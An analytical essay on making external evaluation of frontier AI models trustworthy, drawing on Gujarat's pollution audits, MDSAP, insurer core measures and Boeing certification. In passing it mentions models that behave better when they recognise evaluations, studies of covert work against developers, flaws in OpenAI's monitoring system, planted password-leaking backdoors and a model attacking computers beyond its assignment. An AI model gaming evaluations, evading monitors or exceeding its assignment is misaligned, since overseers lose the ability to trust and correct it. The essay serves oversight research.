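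Each side can explain the six reports in its own favor, but inspecting a random sample of 1,000 of those sessions would help distinguish these explanations. Finding about 30 attacks would support the institute's figure and show that the reporting system misses nearly all attacks. Finding one or none would suggest that the simulation was unrealistic.

Overseers can also check whether a measure ranks models in the same order as their later incident rates. With only four models, a useless measure would produce the right order by chance one time in 24, so a single success is weak evidence. Minor incidents and near misses give overseers more data than disasters do, but the counts are comparable only if developers record them in the same way. Otherwise, a developer that looks harder for incidents will seem to have the more dangerous model.

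Gasser and co-authors also want evaluation frameworks to expire unless somebody revalidates them. Those who want to keep a measure would then have to show that it is still valid, and the expiry date should prompt a review even when nobody has complained.

### Errors that evaluators share

Agreement can come from a shared mistake. Suppose five evaluators each have an 80% chance of classifying a model correctly. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. If they all rely on one faulty set of tasks and therefore make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, even though the evaluators will always agree, with a kappa of 1 and between-laboratory variance close to zero.

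The automated judges seem to have shared some errors. Indira Saravanan and Fraser read accurate answers that the judges had not classified as harmful and found that many probably should have been. Some described historical events or nonviolent crimes. In others, the model gave the harmful information after saying it was for educational purposes only. A fourth judge with similar training might have raised confidence in the result without catching these answers.

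AI evaluators can make the same error in many ways. They may use the same public benchmark, harness or AI judge, or they may all test a model that recognises evaluations and behaves better during them. Back-checks, in which a second team repeats part of an auditor's work, can reveal carelessness but will miss a fault in a method that both teams use. Standardisation makes evaluators' scores comparable, but it also makes such faults more likely to spread.

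Evaluators can reduce the risk of a shared fault by deliberately using different methods. One might write new tasks, another use a different harness, and a third have people read a sample of the answers. If their conclusions still agree, a single faulty component is a less likely explanation. This comparison is less controlled than one with a fixed protocol, and an organiser with enough money would run both.

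Chemists can also send out a sample whose composition they already know. An AI organiser could do something similar by training a hidden flaw into a model, such as a tendency to leak passwords after a particular phrase, and asking evaluators to find it. If four of five teams report that the model is safe, the organiser learns that agreement between them is weak evidence of safety. Finding the flaw would show that the teams can detect the kind of flaw someone thought to plant, which may be easier to detect than flaws that arise by accident.

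## Changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Varied methods protect evaluators from shared mistakes, but not from incentives to leave something out. Larkfield's auditor, for example, did not look beyond a minor lapse because Larkfield decides whether to rehire it. An experiment on polluting factories in India took that decision away from the audited companies.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

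Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor is supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send its report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules already included protections that people now propose for AI. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. The audits were still unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

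Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that needed a particular class of audit. They randomly placed 233 of these in a new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

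1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about 10 days later. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
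4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

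The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new rules. This suggests that the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the new system's particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

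About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories. The regulator keeps its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off utilities at about 10% of the factories. An honest report could therefore lead to severe penalties for a dirty factory. Few AI evaluators' reports can have such consequences, so a developer might change less than these factories did even if its evaluator became completely honest.

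### Why the changes came as a package

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, payment from the pool and back-checks together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. They added pay for accuracy a year later, but gave it to every auditor in the new system at once. Non-randomized evidence suggests that it improved reporting further.

The higher fee would probably not have been enough on its own. It added an average of 21,000 rupees to an auditor's income, but doing the work properly added about 26,000 to its costs, so a dishonest auditor could have taken the extra money and still invented the readings. Duflo and colleagues argue that the other parts also depend on one another. For example, back-checks are a weak deterrent if factories reward lenient auditors with more work.

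For example, again with invented figures, suppose Larkfield's auditor is considering a soft report, which would leave out the hardest checks and the worst news. This saves $30,000 of work and raises the chance that Larkfield renews the contract from 30% to 90%. A renewal brings $100,000 in profit, so the auditor gains another $60,000 on average. If somebody rechecks 20% of reports, and being caught with a soft one costs the auditor $400,000 in future work, the expected penalty is $80,000.

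| Arrangement | Auditor's expected gain from a soft report |
|---|---|
| Larkfield chooses, no rechecks | $90,000 |
| Random assignment, no rechecks | $30,000 |
| Larkfield chooses, 20% of reports rechecked | $10,000 |
| Random assignment, 20% of reports rechecked | −$50,000 |

Only the combination makes honesty more profitable than dishonesty for the auditor. Rechecking 25% of reports would also be enough in this example, even if Larkfield kept the right to choose its auditor, because the expected penalty would rise to $100,000. But these penalties all assume that someone can take future work away from a dishonest auditor.

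The Gujarat accuracy formula averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the back-checks, so errors in opposite directions cancelled out. An auditor whose reading was half a standard deviation too high on one pollutant and equally too low on another could still have looked accurate. This probably mattered little in Gujarat, where auditors usually erred in the factory's favor, but AI evaluators may have reasons to err in either direction.

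### How AI companies have chosen their evaluators

Six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Each agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess its safety practices, NPR reported. Because of the "or", a company could hire an auditor to check whether it followed its own procedures without letting any outsider test its models. The companies are also choosing whom to hire.

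Anthropic had already made Accenture its first choice. On 18 September it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture evaluators, led by the firm's AI business, Faculty, would work inside Anthropic and test its models and safeguards, with access "comparable to an employee's". Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

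Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. A harsh report could therefore damage a product that Accenture both uses and promotes to other businesses. As a large company, Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's evaluation fees more easily than a small nonprofit. But size does not remove the conflict if the auditor earns money from the same client in other ways. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen, a large accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

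Anthropic accepts that paying Accenture directly is not ideal. It is doing so because the work is urgent, but it says that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own money. The $1 billion Anthropic expects to invest comes to about $200 million a year, more than twice the British institute's annual budget. If Anthropic paid even half of that into a common pool, someone other than Anthropic could use it to hire many evaluators.

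OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November:

- **Apollo Research** is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also plans a second test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
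- **Transluce**, a research nonprofit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but thinks that Goodfire's part looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Helping OpenAI debug its training may well make its models safer, but that is a separate job from informing the public about their safety.

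### What the evaluators can see and publish

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements provide less. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, and Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it could be unfavourable.

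If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator would want to meet people like the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring, but they might not choose to meet with the company's knowledge. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

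Apollo will publish two reports. According to its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish something it learned in conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal.

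These terms are better than those of a pilot earlier in the year. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

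| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's new system | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Factory | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | Factory | Central pool | Anthropic | METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Who controls access? | Factory, on dates set in advance | The same, but back-checks are unannounced | Anthropic, which promises employee-like access | OpenAI, within agreed limits |
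| Who may redact? | Nobody; the regulator gets the report | Nobody; the regulator gets the report | No standard yet | OpenAI, on agreed grounds |
| Who rechecks? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges | No arrangement announced | No arrangement announced |

Both AI arrangements resemble Gujarat's old system in how auditors are selected and how their work is rechecked. This does not mean that 29% of AI evaluators' findings are false. Gujarat's auditors competed for thousands of dull, low-priced jobs, while METR and Apollo depend heavily on their scientific reputations and publish much of their work. But the new Gujarat system did not have to rely on an auditor's reputation, and neither AI company has explained how an outsider would detect a careless or lenient report.

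The AI arrangements also let developers remove the evidence readers need to judge a finding, without changing the finding itself. Gujarat's factories could not do this. Both kinds of Gujarat audit went to the regulator, so a factory that disliked a reading had to persuade the auditor to change it.

### The Forum's minimum conditions

On the day that Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) has five conditions:

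1. Evaluators should be independent. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
2. A developer should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to describe their methods, access and findings, and speak freely to the company's board. Any redaction should be limited in time and restricted to interests such as security and privacy.
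4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be safe if they reach them.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, apart from some customer data.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic appears to break the first condition. OpenAI's arrangement does well on the second condition but falls short of the fifth. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions partly meets the third. The Gujarat experiment met the fourth by paying auditors from a fund that the factories did not control. Neither developer has set up such a fund.

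The letter does not call for random assignment or regular rechecks. A developer could meet all five conditions and still invite only evaluators whose previous reports it liked. The signatories treat the conditions as a minimum and eventually want stronger standards.

The Forum's more detailed standard is AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. An evaluator completes a checklist about its independence, access and other conditions of the work, and discloses conflicts of interest. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.

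### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent at all. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces links between AI companies, evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. He says billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded the people who checked oil companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, although METR refuses money from AI companies.

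These links matter for public trust, but one cannot tell from them which way an evaluator would lean. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic might prefer gentle reports about it or harsh ones about its rivals, while a donor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might prefer alarming reports about every developer. Cutting all these ties would exclude many people who know how advanced models work, since a large share of them gained that knowledge at AI companies.

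After people involved in the Forum's work referred him to AEF-1, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticised it in detail. His main objections are:

- **Past and future jobs.** The employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who has just left the company, or is negotiating to join it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.
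- **Competitors.** The standard bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it, but AEF-1 would not rule out the arrangement on that ground.
- **Relatives and donors.** The rules miss some interests held through family and friends, and an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
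- **Future access.** An evaluator may soften a report because it hopes the developer will invite it back.

The first objection is the easiest to address, by adding a time limit and a question about job talks to the checklist. Bak-Coleman's example suggests that the checklist can miss a real conflict, but that this is not always harmful. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company, and the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's published disclosures for the job talks, so readers could learn about the conflict even though the checklist didn't ask about it. They would have been better protected if the evaluator had not worked on the assessment.

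His examples show relationships rather than altered findings, so they do not fully support his description of the evaluations as "clearly captured". The fourth objection, that evaluators want to be invited back, is the most serious because disclosure cannot solve it. The motive is already well known, and a complete list of an evaluator's shares, relatives and former employers would not remove it as long as the developer sends the invitations. The Forum does not appear to have published a detailed reply.

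### Checking the quality of audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader system in which auditors verify developers' safety claims using deep access to nonpublic information. Audits would cover released products, security, internal use of models and company decisions. Auditors would choose their own metrics and criteria, and a conclusion would lapse automatically when its main assumptions no longer held.

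Each audit would have one of four assurance levels, showing how much the auditor had to take on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice. At level 2, which the paper recommends soon for the most advanced developers, auditors see more and rely less on the company's statements. At level 4, which like level 3 is not yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The labels would help readers distinguish between audits that involve very different amounts of work. But because a level only describes how the auditor was supposed to work, readers would still need another way to judge how well it did so.

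Brundage and colleagues propose that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent studies of the quality of audits and publish the results. They also want an accreditation scheme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to oversee the accountants who audit public companies.

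A body like this would supply the rechecks and the credible threat to an auditor's future work that the Gujarat regulator had and AI lacks. It would not by itself change who chooses and pays the auditor. American companies still hire their own accountants, and Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms to stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and research into other ways to pay auditors. The summary of their proposals calls this research urgent but doesn't select a payment method.

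The paper has dozens of authors, some from organisations that evaluate AI or hope to, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. These organisations would gain from a larger market for audits but might lose work under strict accreditation, so these authors' support for accreditation is somewhat more persuasive than their support for more auditing.

### Random assignment with few evaluators

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can examine a leading AI model, and they specialise. If a lottery assigned a biology group to look for deception in training records, the report would be independent but poor. The organiser would have to hold a separate draw for each subject, perhaps with only three or four entrants, or let the winner bring in specialists.

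Random assignment keeps its main benefit even when the pool is small. If a coin toss decides between two qualified evaluators, each gets half the work on average, however harsh its reports are. Letting developers reject evaluators would do more damage. A developer that may strike one of four names before the draw can remove the strictest evaluator. That evaluator then gets no work from the developer, and the others learn to avoid being the strictest. Developers could still object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest, but the organiser would have to rule on the objection.

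Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave too few eligible evaluators. Suppose six evaluators are qualified and each has a 50% chance of a disqualifying tie to any given developer. If the ties are independent, each developer has an 11% chance of having fewer than two eligible evaluators. Across six developers, the chance that at least one has fewer than two is about 50%, or about 89% if only four evaluators are qualified. Rules as strict as a 48-month limit on past employment might therefore have to apply to individuals rather than whole organisations, so that an organisation could take part by leaving the person with the conflict off the team.

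Developers also fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and a lottery would regularly send the same people to competing companies. But Accenture expects to work for several developers anyway, so the companies apparently consider this risk manageable. An organiser could vet evaluators in advance and assign them by lottery for a year at a time, since a team that arrives a week before a release would spend most of that week learning the systems.

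Random rechecks need fewer qualified organisations than random assignment does. Apollo is assessing four claims about OpenAI's models. If each claim independently had a 20% chance of being rechecked, as in Gujarat, there would be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that none would be. It would be better to recheck one claim from every report, drawn at random after Apollo had finished the report. The rechecking team should not be competing for the same contracts. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the rechecks belonged to a different class of auditor and never audited the factories in the sample. A government institute could do the rechecks for AI if it had access to the same model and records.

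Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be much harder. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and procedures, so a large difference usually meant that the auditor was wrong. Two honest AI evaluators can get very different scores from the same model. An evaluator that found a subtle flaw might even lose money because the rechecking team missed it. The rechecking team could instead try to reproduce the reported flaw from the evaluator's instructions, which would expose false alarms but not flaws the evaluator failed to report.

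Planting flaws makes it possible to reward evaluators for finding problems. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), who proposed that an employer secretly change something at random and pay the monitor according to whether the monitor reports it. In Gujarat, pollution varies enough on its own that back-checks could serve the same purpose without planted changes. An AI organiser could pay a bonus to teams that find a planted flaw, as long as the developer's staff did not tell them where to look.

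Someone would also need the authority to run the draw. The European Commission has the power to appoint independent experts and could choose them by lot from a vetted list. The White House Accord gives nobody such a power in the United States, but its six signatories could create one by contract. Each would pay a fixed amount into a fund and accept whichever evaluator a neutral body drew. A company that joined could no longer choose a friendly evaluator, so investors and the public could infer something about how it expected to perform from its willingness to join.

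## Which measures to share and which to keep separate

An evaluator that no longer depends on the developer may still produce results that nobody can compare with other evaluators' results. Larkfield might receive honest reports from the institute, the auditor and two foreign governments but not know what they jointly require. Overseers could reduce this problem by agreeing on some measures. American health insurers, medical device regulators and US federal agencies have each tried a different way to do this.

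### Common measures for doctors

A doctor in the United States may treat patients covered by many insurers, each with its own measures of good care. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. CMS's *Core Measures* says insurers' differing requirements cause "confusion and complexity". In 2015 AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, convened insurers, officials, doctors, employers and consumer organisations to choose core measures for each clinical field. Membership of this group, the Core Quality Measures Collaborative, is voluntary (*CQMC Implementation Guide*, 2022). It released its first seven sets of measures in February 2016 (CMS, 2016).

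Insurers can share some measures and keep others of their own. The Center for Health Care Strategies explains that states often divide a common set into core measures, which everyone must use, and a menu of optional ones. Suppose a clinic deals with five insurers that each require 20 measures, with no overlap, so it reports 100 in total. If all five insurers replace 12 of their measures with the same shared 12, the clinic reports 12 + (5 × 8) = 52, which cuts its reporting nearly in half.

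CMS said commercial insurers would adopt the core sets as their contracts came up for renewal, so a clinic could wait years for the benefit. Still, competing insurers can evidently maintain a common list for a decade. AHIP's *CQMC Updates Core Measure Sets to Strengthen Focus on Health Outcomes* (2026) reported that the group had more than 75 member organisations and had just updated nine sets. These figures don't show whether patients are healthier as a result.

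The 2026 update removed some measures because nearly everyone now does well on them. AI evaluators face the same choice when every leading model passes a test. Dropping the test saves money, but evaluators could then miss a later model that would fail it. If the test covers a serious danger, keeping a cheap version running would be safer.

### One audit for five regulators

A company that sells heart monitors in five countries could face five inspections of the same factory. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use one audit. A private audit firm checks the factory against ISO 13485, a common international standard for quality management, and against each country's additional rules. The regulators assess the audit firms together and watch each one carry out three audits before fully recognising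 it.

The regulators also needed a common way to describe faults. *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012), from GHTF, a group of regulators and companies, found the usual labels "major" and "minor" too coarse and proposed a five-point scale. The current version, in FDA's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021), grades a fault by adding up points for four of its features.

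| Feature of the fault | Points |
|---|---|
| Effect on the safety or performance of devices | 3 if direct, 1 if indirect |
| A recent audit found the same kind of fault | 1 |
| The company had no required procedure and also failed to do the work properly | 1 |
| Faulty devices reached the market | 1 |

The total can reach 6, which auditors record as a 5. A factory that skips the quarterly radiation checks needed to keep its products sterile starts at 3. One that skips a yearly check required only by its own manual, with no sign of a safety problem, starts at 1. In the 2012 version, a missing procedure was enough to add a point, but now the company must also have failed to do the work, so the grade depends less on paperwork.

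Some deadlines depend on the grades. If an auditor finds a grade 5 fault, or more than two grade 4 faults, it must notify the regulators within five working days, according to FDA's *Post-Audit Activities and Timeline Policy* (2022). It then has 45 days from the end of the audit to send the full report, instead of the usual 90. The manufacturer must send a plan to fix its faults within 15 days and, within 30 days, evidence of the fixes for the most serious ones, according to SAI Assurance's *Understanding the MDSAP Non-Conformance Scoring and Audit Report*. The auditor updates its record of each fault until someone verifies that the fix works.

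The exchange form deliberately has no overall grade for the audit, and each regulator decides what to do with the results. South Korea, an affiliate of the programme, may waive its own factory inspection when it receives an MDSAP report, but it inspects if the report contains two grade 4 faults. The five-day notice requires three. Kang-hyun Kim of the Korean ministry described this rule in *Using MDSAP in reliance*, in the same session as Ishibashi (2026). Korea can therefore use the other regulators' evidence and set its own limit on acceptable risk.

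The programme's pilot, from 2014 to 2016, showed how hard it is to satisfy several regulators with one document. The regulators originally planned to test whether they drew consistent conclusions from the same report, but dropped this test because they each review reports against different criteria, according to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017). Instead, they asked whether each regulator could use a report to support its decisions. All four regulators in this part of the study could use 36 of 61 reports, or 59%, compared with a target of more than 80%.

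This result is less bad than it looks. If four regulators each accept 88% of reports, and their rejections are unrelated, only about 60% of reports will satisfy all four. For 80% of reports to satisfy all four, each regulator would have to accept about 95%. In the pilot, three of the four regulators met the target individually. Many of the rejected reports became usable after the auditors clarified them. The regulators also made the report template more specific.

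Only 161 factories had volunteered for the programme by the end of 2016, about half the target. Canada then made the audit compulsory for all but the lowest-risk devices, and Ishibashi now counts 7,357 active sites. In a 2024 Japanese survey that he cites, 85% of organisations said MDSAP had let them reduce on-site audits, and 67.5% saw a cost benefit, though those percentages could have come from as few as 40 respondents. In *MDSAP’s Final Pilot Report* (2017), Grant Ramaley of the equipment maker Aseptico argued that the programme increased confidence "at too great a cost".

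None of these figures shows whether devices became safer. Regulators also limit when they rely on the audits. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* explains that the agency can accept them in place of routine inspections. They cannot replace inspections prompted by a suspected problem or tied to a product's approval, according to ECA Academy's *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices*.

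An AI version of MDSAP would best suit the auditor's job of checking whether a developer follows its procedures. MDSAP examines how a factory manages quality, which would not show how well a particular heart monitor works. A similar audit of Larkfield would not show whether its model can hack into a bank.

### Joint goals for separate agencies

Agencies that share a measure may still want different things. In its 2023 guidance on collaboration between federal agencies, the GAO advises them to define common outcomes, clarify who does what, hold one another accountable and put the agreement in writing.

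Agencies first need to know whether they define the goal's terms the same way. In 2010 the GAO reported that federal agencies defined homelessness differently. The housing department focused on people in shelters or on the streets, while schools also counted children whose families had lost their homes and moved in with others. Schools have good reason to help those children, so a single definition would not have suited everyone. A common vocabulary would at least let officials see which groups each figure included.

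The housing and veterans' departments later adopted a joint goal of reducing homelessness among veterans. The number of homeless veterans counted on one night each January roughly halved between 2010 and 2020. Congress also paid for many more housing vouchers during that time, so it is hard to say how much the joint goal contributed.

An AI institute and a regulator could share responsibility for ensuring that every serious finding leads, within 60 days, to a verified fix or a published reason for not making one. Neither could meet the goal alone. The institute would have less reason to complete easy evaluations just to raise its total, and the regulator would have less reason to ignore reports that arrive at an awkward time. But each could blame the other for a missed deadline, so they would have to agree in advance on who is responsible for each step.

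### Reporting AI tests in the same way

AI developers could also report different tests in a common form. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, is a checklist for reporting how well a model answers questions relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Its criteria include stating the exact model version, which safeguards were on, how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities, and how human experts performed. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

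*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, 8 were only partly met at best, and 7 were not met by any. The reporting on any single test was much worse than this combined record.

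| Report | Criteria at least partly met for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Developers could therefore improve their reports considerably by copying one another. Google's report gave confidence intervals for a virology test but omitted the human experts' scores, while the other two reports did the reverse. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six results and found that Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is inexact because the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test.

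Missing details can also hide progress. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, which requires all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first result could have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

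None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that a developer could remove sensitive details from an example, or show the full method to an independent third party who then vouches for it. They do not think a developer has to treat the results that would change its conclusion as binding thresholds. Even a non-binding statement would make it harder for Larkfield to decide, after seeing an alarming result, that the test had never mattered much.

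The comparison is limited because its three authors helped write STREAM, some of the scoring was subjective, and the reports date from spring 2025. The authors resolved their disagreements as a group and let the companies respond. A bigger limit is that STREAM measures whether readers can interpret a test, so a developer could report an easy test perfectly. If investors began to rank companies by their STREAM scores, developers would have a reason to choose easy tests and report them well.

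STREAM also calls for developers to report how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant. Few other reporting rules would let an outsider learn that the institute considered a result alarming and Larkfield did not.

### Standards for testing and management

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments are hard to compare, partly because technical standards are lacking. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, and companies can pay auditors to certify that they follow it. A companion standard from 2025 sets requirements for the certifiers. These standards could do for AI roughly what ISO 13485 does for medical devices, but they do not specify how to test a model for dangerous abilities or which results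 are acceptable.

A standard for tests could specify either the test itself or how evaluators describe it. The Forum's report distinguishes between repeating a developer's method to confirm its result and using a different method to check its conclusion. An evaluator needs Larkfield's tasks and settings to check whether its 78% is correct, but may learn more about whether the model is dangerous from tasks Larkfield has never seen. A single standard test would help evaluators confirm results but could make it harder to judge whether a model is dangerous.

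### A duty to answer, fix and recheck

Under the AI laws in California and New York, an outside evaluator that finds a weakness in a simulation may have no right to a response. This gap matters more because the Belfer Center found that 14% of significant-risk findings had a qualifying public response.

Overseers could adapt the MDSAP deadlines. Suppose the institute reports that Larkfield's model attacked computers outside its assignment in 3% of runs. Larkfield would have 15 days to propose a fix or explain why it disagrees, and 30 days to provide evidence for whichever it chose. The finding would stay open until the institute had tested the corrected model with enough runs to detect a real improvement. If the details could help attackers, a public register could show only the finding's grade and whether it was open or closed.

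The option to disagree with a finding matters more in AI evaluation than in a factory inspection. Inspectors would agree that a sterilisation record is missing, but two competent evaluators can honestly reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer that had to fix every reported problem could waste months on errors in the tests. Giving a written reason for disagreeing takes less time, and a third party can check it.

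The grading rules might also change how Larkfield's auditor records the failure to repeat the safety tests, which the auditor called a minor lapse. Under the FDA guidelines, an auditor who could cite several requirements chooses the one that gives the highest grade, and prefers a duty to do something over a duty to document it. A skipped safety test would therefore probably start at a grade of 3. If Larkfield had also skipped the test before the previous release, the grade would be 4.

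Neither grade would trigger a five-day notice by itself. If Larkfield planned to release the model next week, the regulators might receive the full report months too late. An AI scheme would need shorter deadlines before a release, or a rule that a grade 4 finding delays the release until somebody has looked at the finding.

### Did Boeing's schedule become the regulator's?

Overseers who align their measures with one another may also move closer to the company they oversee. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017, after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

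Some evidence suggests that Boeing's priorities influenced certification. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over how to protect the MAX's rudder cables. In a 2016 Boeing survey, more than a third of the responding employees who did delegated work perceived undue pressure. But the cables played no part in the crashes, and the survey was not limited to the MAX.

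The FAA's official goals also moved towards speed. Congress told the agency in 2012 to streamline certification. In October 2018, Congress required performance goals that included cutting delays and making full use of delegation. An agency that counts delegated work as success has a reason to delegate more, even if the company does the work badly. But the FAA had certified the MAX 19 months before the 2018 law, so the law cannot explain that decision.

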